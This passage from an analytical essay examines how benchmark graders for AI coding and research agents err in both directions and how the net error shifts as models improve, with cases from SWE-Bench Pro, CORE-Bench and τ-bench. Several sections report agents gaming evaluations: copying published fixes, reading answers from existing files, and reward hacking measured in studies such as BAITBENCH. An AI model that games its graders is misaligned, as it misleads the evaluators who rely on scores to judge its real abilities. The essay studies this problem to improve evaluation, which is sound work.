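But several of the cases don't follow the pattern:

- **BIRD compares results exactly, and about a third of the changed answers were wrong passes or became wrong after the corrections.** Four of the 16 agents lost points overall. An exact comparison is strict only if the stored answer is right and the data can distinguish a good query from a bad one.
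- **WebArena uses text matching, but its scores are too high.** Part of its grader looks for the stored answer anywhere in the agent's reply, which is much more lenient than comparing the whole reply.
- **τ-bench has a state check that an idle agent can often satisfy, but HAL's scores for the general harness were too low.** The missing grades outweighed whatever the lenient check had added.
- **A model judge isn't always lenient.** On web tasks, the judge studied in *Back to Basics* made most of its confirmed mistakes by failing good runs.
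- **SWE-Bench Pro has features from both halves of the table.** Its strict tests cause wrong failures, and the published fixes let agents pass by copying, so the net error can differ from one model to the next.

The exceptions suggest that these features are better at predicting which errors a benchmark is likely to have than at predicting the net error. To estimate the net error, an evaluator also needs to know how often each fault affects real runs, which depends on the agent and the harness. On τ-bench, connecting a harness incorrectly moved scores by 13 points in one direction and 29 in the other, more than most effects of the tasks themselves.

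The cases that fit this explanation may also fit it less well than they appear to, because auditors tend to look where they expect to find mistakes. Zanoli and colleagues examined the columns that didn't match, and Zhu and colleagues looked for ways to pass without the required skill. If both teams had checked just as carefully for errors in the opposite direction, some of the errors might have shrunk or changed direction. Two of the audits that counted changes in both directions against a corrected or independent standard, Jin and Zhu's of BIRD and Datacurve's of SWE-Bench Pro, found errors of each kind, and wrong failures were more common than wrong passes.

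### The two errors side by side

In the table below, errors are in percentage points unless marked otherwise. A positive net error means the score was too high. The τ²-bench figures were calculated by treating the newer criteria as correct.

| Benchmark and agent | Upward error | Downward error | Net error | Both sides examined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELT-Bench, SWE-Agent | Not measured | 9.9 | −9.9 if every pass was right | No, almost entirely failures |
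| BIRD, average of 16 agents | 8.0 | 16.4 | −8.4 | Yes, but some questions also changed |
| τ-bench airline on HAL, general harness | Not measured | 13 | −13 if the existing grades were right | No, mainly the ungraded runs |
| τ-bench retail, Chen's harness | 28.8 | 0 | +28.8 | Yes, but only for the database check |
| τ²-bench airline, older criteria | Not separated | Not separated | −2.5 to +7, depending on the model | Yes |
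| KernelBench | 31 | Not measured | Unknown | No |
| WebArena | 5.2% | Not measured | Unknown | No |
| SWE-bench Verified, flagged tasks dropped | Not separated | Not separated | Unknown | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Datacurve's audit | 8.5 | 24 | −15.5 | Yes, by a model judge on 30 tasks |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 with answers closed off | 14.1 | Not measured | Unknown | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro and its V2 repair, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not separated | Not separated | Unknown, since the conditions differed | No |

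## How the balance moves as models grow stronger

A more capable agent produces more correct solutions that overly strict tests can reject and fewer wrong solutions that overly lenient tests can accept. The net error in its score will therefore usually differ from a weaker agent's, even if the tests stay the same.

### The balance point

Let *s* be the true solve rate, *a* the chance that the grader accepts wrong work, and *b* the chance that it rejects correct work. Wrong work makes up 1 − *s* of the runs, so the wrong passes are *a*(1 − *s*) of all runs. The wrong failures are *bs*. Subtracting gives:

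**net error = a(1 − s) − bs**

The reported score is *s* plus this net error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses the same relation for a faulty model judge. The net error is zero at only one true solve rate, the balance point:

**s = a ÷ (a + b)**

For a grader that accepts 10% of wrong work and rejects 20% of correct work, the balance point is one third:

| True solve rate | Wrong passes | Wrong failures | Net error | Reported score |
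|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0 | 4.0 | +4.0 | 24.0% |
| 33.3% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0 | 33.3% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 10.0 | −5.0 | 45.0% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 16.0 | −14.0 | 66.0% |

The same grader makes a weak agent's score 4 points too high and a strong agent's score 14 points too low. The true success rate at which the errors cancel depends only on the ratio of the grader's two error rates. It is 50% if the two rates are equal, and 75% if the rate of accepting wrong work is three times the rate of rejecting correct work.

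Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro suggests that the same grader could score strong agents too low and weak agents too high. If the audited agents passed 55% of their runs, the judge's figures imply that the grader accepted about 29% of wrong work and rejected about 34% of correct work. The errors would then cancel for an agent that truly solved about 46% of the tasks. The audited scores were 15.5 points too low on average, but with the same error rates, an agent that truly solved 20% of the tasks would score about 16 points too high.

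When an agent solves very few of a benchmark's tasks, even a low rate of wrongly accepted work can inflate its score. If the agent solves 1% of the tasks, and the grader accepts 2% of wrong work and rejects 20% of correct work, the reported score is 2.8%, and about seven in ten of the passes are wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers the same problem in content moderation, where a language model labels posts that break a platform's rules. If one post in a thousand breaks the rules, and the model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, the measured rate is almost double the true one.

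### Why the error rates don't stay fixed

The rates *a* and *b* are averages over tasks, so they can change when an agent starts to solve different tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and its tests are fair except on 20 of the hard tasks, where they reject all correct work. A weak agent solves 40 easy tasks and no hard ones, so the grader never rejects its correct work. A strong agent solves all the easy tasks and 40 hard ones, including 16 with bad tests. The grader rejects those 16 of its 90 correct solutions, or about 18%.

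A stronger agent may also write a valid solution that the test authors never thought of, which raises *b* further. But it may be better at guessing what the instructions left out, which lowers *b*. Recent scores on SWE-bench Verified suggest that this second effect, or something that looks like it, has been large. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, list scores from the evaluation company Vals AI for five recent models:

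| Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 93.4% |

If Claude Opus 5 attempted all 500 tasks, it failed only 15. Aggarwal and Hu counted 117 tasks with overly strict tests, so Opus 5 must have passed at least 102 of them, or 87%. The average leaderboard entry in their study passed 31% of these tasks. Its failures on them lowered its score by about 16 points, and Aggarwal and Hu's regrading attributed at most nine of those points to wrong failures. Opus 5 can have lost at most three points to wrong failures, so its score is too high if more than about 3% of its passes are wrong.

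These scores rule out a fixed *b* of 0.2 for this benchmark, since a perfect agent would then score only 80%. They don't show why *b* fell. The models may infer missing requirements from the surrounding code, remember the published fixes, or find those fixes during the run. All three remove wrong failures under the instruction standard. Under the no-lookup standard, a model that finds and copies the fix replaces a wrong failure with a wrong pass.

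Shortcut use can also grow with skill, which raises *a*. Luo and colleagues compared successive models on SWE-Bench Pro tasks that all the models in each comparison had passed. Their judging system confirmed deliberate shortcuts by Claude Opus 4.7 on 12 of 49 tasks and by Claude Fable 5 on 36, including 25 where Opus 4.7 had no confirmed shortcut. Only one task had a confirmed shortcut by Opus 4.7 alone. Among OpenAI's models, the count rose from 2 of 104 tasks for GPT-5.1 to 71 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the no-lookup standard, wrong passes thus made up a steeply rising share of all passes, whereas with fixed error rates that share should shrink as agents improve.

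Longer tasks may push in the same direction. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents chains of steps and measures how often they exploit the evaluation. The rate is low for chains of one or two steps and jumps at five. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against something hidden from the agent, such as held-out data, so the agent can no longer confirm its own work. Evaluators tend to give stronger agents longer tasks, so *a* could rise even if the agents' habits stayed the same.

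*SpecBench* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compares coding agents' scores on visible tests and held-out tests, and finds that the gap shrinks for stronger models but never reaches zero. Nearly all the models do well on the visible tests, so the gap mostly measures how much of their work falls short. This fits the baseline formula with an *a* close to 1, where the grader is just as lenient with stronger models but has less bad work to accept. The comparison uses scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as a rough measure of strength, so it is a weak guide to how today's best agents differ.

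### How growing shortcut use can reverse the drift

Suppose three successive models truly solve 20%, 40% and 60% of the tasks, and the grader rejects 20% of each model's correct work. In the first scenario, the grader also accepts 10% of each model's failed attempts. In the second, the later models learn to find published answers when they get stuck, so the grader accepts 10%, 35% and 70% of the three models' failed attempts, respectively.

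| True solve rate | Net error, *a* fixed | Reported, *a* fixed | Net error, *a* growing | Reported, *a* growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +4 | 24% | +4 | 24% |
| 40% | −2 | 38% | +13 | 53% |
| 60% | −8 | 52% | +16 | 76% |

If error rates stay fixed as models grow stronger, the benchmark score goes from too high to too low. With the same tests and true solve rates, growing shortcut use instead makes the score increasingly inflated.

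This can't continue as the true solve rate approaches 100%. To keep the score from being too low, *a* has to be at least *bs* ÷ (1 − *s*). With *b* at 0.2, that is 5% for an agent that solves 20% of the tasks, 20% for one that solves half, and 80% for one that solves 80%. Unless *b* falls, the score is too low above a true solve rate of about 83%, even if all wrong work passes, because too few unsolved tasks remain for shortcuts to make up the loss.

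The example assumes that agents take shortcuts only on tasks they can't solve, but Opus 4.8 took many on tasks it could probably have solved. Under the no-lookup standard, each of those runs lowers the true solve rate and adds a wrong pass, so the score could be far too high even for a very capable agent.

### CORE-Bench near its ceiling

CORE-Bench Hard is the best-documented case of a benchmark whose faults were found as agents improved. In each of its 45 tasks, the agent must install a published paper's software, run its code and answer questions about the results. When the developers built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%.

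In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench in the benchmark's own harness. Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, where it scored 78%, and told the developers that the grader had rejected several correct answers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the developers' account, explains that they had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval of those results. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, so the grader failed answers that differed only by floating-point error. Other questions were vague enough to have more than one valid answer.

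The developers checked Opus 4.5's answers, regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one task because a dataset it needed was no longer online. The score rose from 78% to 95%, with two failures remaining. A score of 77.8% on 45 tasks leaves ten failures, but the regraded tasks, the removed task and the remaining failures total eleven. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's page on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, gives the corrected score as 95.5%, which matches 42 of 44 tasks. Probably seven of the ten failures were grading errors, one was on an unsolvable task and two were real.

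This correction moved the score by almost 18 points, but the developers describe checking only the failures. In June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues published an audit that looked for errors in both directions:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong stored answer | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, and the stored answer is the lowest |
| Faulty or vague question | 3 | The question asks for the accuracy on "a test dataset" without saying which one |
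| Grading error | 7 | The agent reports the unrounded value from a text file, and the grader expects the rounded value from a figure |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The dataset's web address no longer works |
| Answer available without reproducing the paper | 20 | The agent can get the answer by counting rows in a file that came with the task |

The first four rows cover the 15 task errors, which mostly lower scores. The faults in the last row can raise them. Four tasks had both kinds of fault, so 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one.

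#### The questions they asked of each trajectory

Nadgir and colleagues had a language model read the trajectories and flag suspicious ones. The questions depended on the grade:

- **If the grader failed the run:** Did the agent do the intended task from start to finish and give a logically correct answer?
- **If the grader passed the run:** Did the agent fail to reproduce the paper properly, or do the wrong final calculation?
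- **For every run:** Could the agent read the answer from a file that existed before it ran anything, or get it with a trivial operation on such a file?

The researchers then compared the grade with two judgments, one about the agent's process and one about its final calculation. If the process and calculation were both right but the grader had failed the run, the researchers corrected the task or the grading. If the agent had passed by guessing the answer or taking it from an existing file, they removed the task. They made no change if the agent had run only the part of the paper's code that it needed, as long as its calculation was right. This standard is fairly lenient, and a stricter evaluator would count more wrong passes.

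The researchers read every failed task by hand, but only the passed tasks that the model had flagged. A shortcut that the model missed would have stayed in the benchmark.

Researchers found some faults only because several strong agents failed in the same way. In one task, the developers had run the code three times and got the same answer each time. Later, several agents failed the task without making any visible mistake, so the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied from run to run.

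Earlier agents rarely got far enough to show these faults, because they often failed to install the right software versions. The pattern is similar on Terminal-Bench, where the weakest agents mostly run out of time and fewer of their runs finish with a wrong answer, according to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026). A run that ends early can't give a correct answer that a faulty key would reject. The analysis excludes the roughly 27% of runs that ended in infrastructure errors.

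The researchers saw the same thing on a second set of tasks, from fields such as physics and engineering. They started with 30 tasks, read the trajectories of three agents, and ended up with 24 after removals, edits and additions. After reading the failed runs from 12 stronger configurations, they regraded one task and removed five more, about a fifth of the set, whose faults a careful audit with good agents had missed.

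#### Scores on the corrected version

Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 of CORE-Bench's original 45 tasks, edited 15 and added ten, leaving 39 in v1.1. Scores stayed near the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in the benchmark's own harness, and several configurations of OpenAI's Codex harness scored 97.4%, each failing one task. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for the perfect score extends down to 91%, so the ranking at the top means little.

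These scores don't show the net error of the old version. Opus 4.5 in the benchmark's own harness went from 42% on the original to 82.1% on v1.1. The 15 task errors could account for at most 33 points of this gain, so the rest must come from changes in the tasks or the runs. In Claude Code, the same model scored 89.7% on v1.1, a little below the regraded 95.5%. Shortcuts may have slightly raised the regraded score, but the difference is well within sampling error, and v1.1 dropped a third of the original tasks.

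### Why faults dominate the last failures

Failures contain wrong failures and right ones. As an agent improves, the right failures disappear because the agent starts solving those tasks, while the wrong failures stay or grow. The share of failures that are wrong is:

**bs ÷ (bs + (1 − a)(1 − s))**

With the grader from the first example, which accepts 10% of wrong work and rejects 20% of correct work:

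| True solve rate | Share of failures that are wrong | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 33% |
| 50% | 18% | 11% |
| 80% | 47% | 3% |
| 95% | 81% | 0.7% |

Even if a grader rejects only 5% of correct work, about half of the solutions it marks as failures are correct when the true solve rate is 95%.

CORE-Bench fits the pattern, since about seven of Opus 4.5's last ten failures there should not have counted as failures. After the repairs, Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failures on v1.1 by cause. Ten came from four runs in Claude Code and Codex, and only one of those was a mismatch in the answer's format, while the rest were wrong calculations and timeouts. Errors were similarly concentrated in SWE-Bench Pro, where repairing the instructions let every frontier system solve 15 of 18 tasks that all earlier configurations had failed.

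*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a 0% pass rate over many attempts as a warning sign of a broken task or grader. The warning is stronger when the failing agents do well on the rest of the benchmark. It is still only a reason to check the task and grader, because a task can simply be hard, and two of Opus 4.5's ten failures were real.

When an agent fails few runs, wrongly marked failures lower its score only slightly, even if they make up most of its failures. If an agent fails 3% of its runs and 81% of those should have passed, its score is about 2.4 points too low. When scores are near 100%, a small rate of wrong passes matters as much as all the failures combined, and finding that rate requires checking a sample of the passes.

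### Do model families differ more than generations?

An apparent trend in shortcut use across model generations could instead reflect who trained each model and how. There is decent evidence that shortcut use differs widely between models released at about the same time. *BAITBENCH* (2026) put optional shortcuts into machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents. The share of submissions that used a shortcut ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models trained heavily with reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited the evaluation far more often than models tuned for production use, which almost never did. Datacurve found copying by Claude models and none by GPT models.

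But the rate of shortcuts can change quickly within a model family. GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to the GPT models in Datacurve's audit, took shortcuts on 68% of the tasks that Luo and colleagues compared. GPT-6 Astra then took none. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. The drops at the two companies, 68 and 62 points, are both larger than the 55-point spread among the seven agents in *BAITBENCH*. Neither family nor generation is therefore a reliable guide to the next model's behaviour.

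Some of the swings may have little to do with the models, because the runs that Luo and colleagues compared had different settings. They say a change in settings may have contributed to the fall, and they don't attribute it to better alignment. Their method also drops tasks that a newer model fails. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 used shortcuts on 12 of those. Dropping these tasks explains only a small part of the fall, because Fable 5 also used shortcuts on two thirds of the 36 tasks that both models passed.

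The task seems to matter at least as much as the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Luo and colleagues report the highest rate among these releases for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.8%, and rates below 5% for the Claude models. In *BAITBENCH*, the rate ranged from 16.3% on one family of tasks to 82.5% on another, while a prompt that stressed valid methods lowered it by only about six points. Cursor's gaps grew with each generation of Opus, but on a benchmark where the answers were easy to reach.

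If the error rates stay the same, a rising solve rate must move the net error downward. Whether shortcuts outweigh that movement is less certain, because it depends on the release and on which shortcuts its environment leaves open, so evaluators have to measure it for each model.

### What a drifting net error does to measured progress

A constant net error doesn't distort progress. If every score is 15 points too low, the differences between them are right. The distortion comes from the change:

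**reported improvement = true improvement + change in net error**

With fixed error rates, the reported improvement is 1 − *a* − *b* times the true one. The first example's grader shrinks every gain by 30%, so a true rise from 20% to 80% is reported as a rise from 24% to 66%. In the example with growing shortcut use, a true rise of 40 points is reported as 52. The same grader can make progress look slower or faster than it is, depending on how agents exploit its weaknesses.

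*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that when an automatic scorer compares two prompts, the error in the comparison is the difference between the two net errors. Equal error rates don't make this difference zero when the true rates differ, so a grader's overall accuracy reveals little about whether it measures improvement correctly. When Cursor re-ran SWE-Bench Pro with the answers closed off, Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point and Opus 4.8's by about 14, so about 13 points of the reported improvement between them would disappear in that setup. The effect on time horizons can be much larger, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

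Correcting only the newest model's score can exaggerate its improvement over earlier models. The CORE-Bench Hard leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.2% in Claude Code and Opus 4.5 at 77.8%, or 95.5% after manual checks. Nobody has published a similar correction for Sonnet 4.5. The improvement is about 16 points between the automatic scores, but 33 if only Opus's score is corrected. If the grader rejected the same share of Sonnet's correct answers as it did of Opus's, about one in six, and passed no wrong answers from either model, Sonnet's true score would be about 75% and the improvement about 21 points. Sonnet's true score may be lower than that, since weaker agents seem to reach fewer of the benchmark's faults.

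To avoid this, evaluators need to audit old and new models in the same way, and an audit of one model doesn't carry over to the next. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) presents model-based scanners that look for four kinds of fault in trajectories: exposed answers and tasks that reward guessing, which can raise a score, and broken tools and ambiguous answer formats, which can lower it. The scanners found confirmed faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that random manual checks would probably have missed, but their accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks and models.

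Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many clean trajectories it takes to rule out a fault rate of 5% or more. Human reviewers who catch 80% of faults would need to read about 75 trajectories without finding one. A scanner that catches half would need about 120. The result applies only to that benchmark and model, so an evaluator who wants to know how much of a ten-point improvement is real has to check trajectories for both models.
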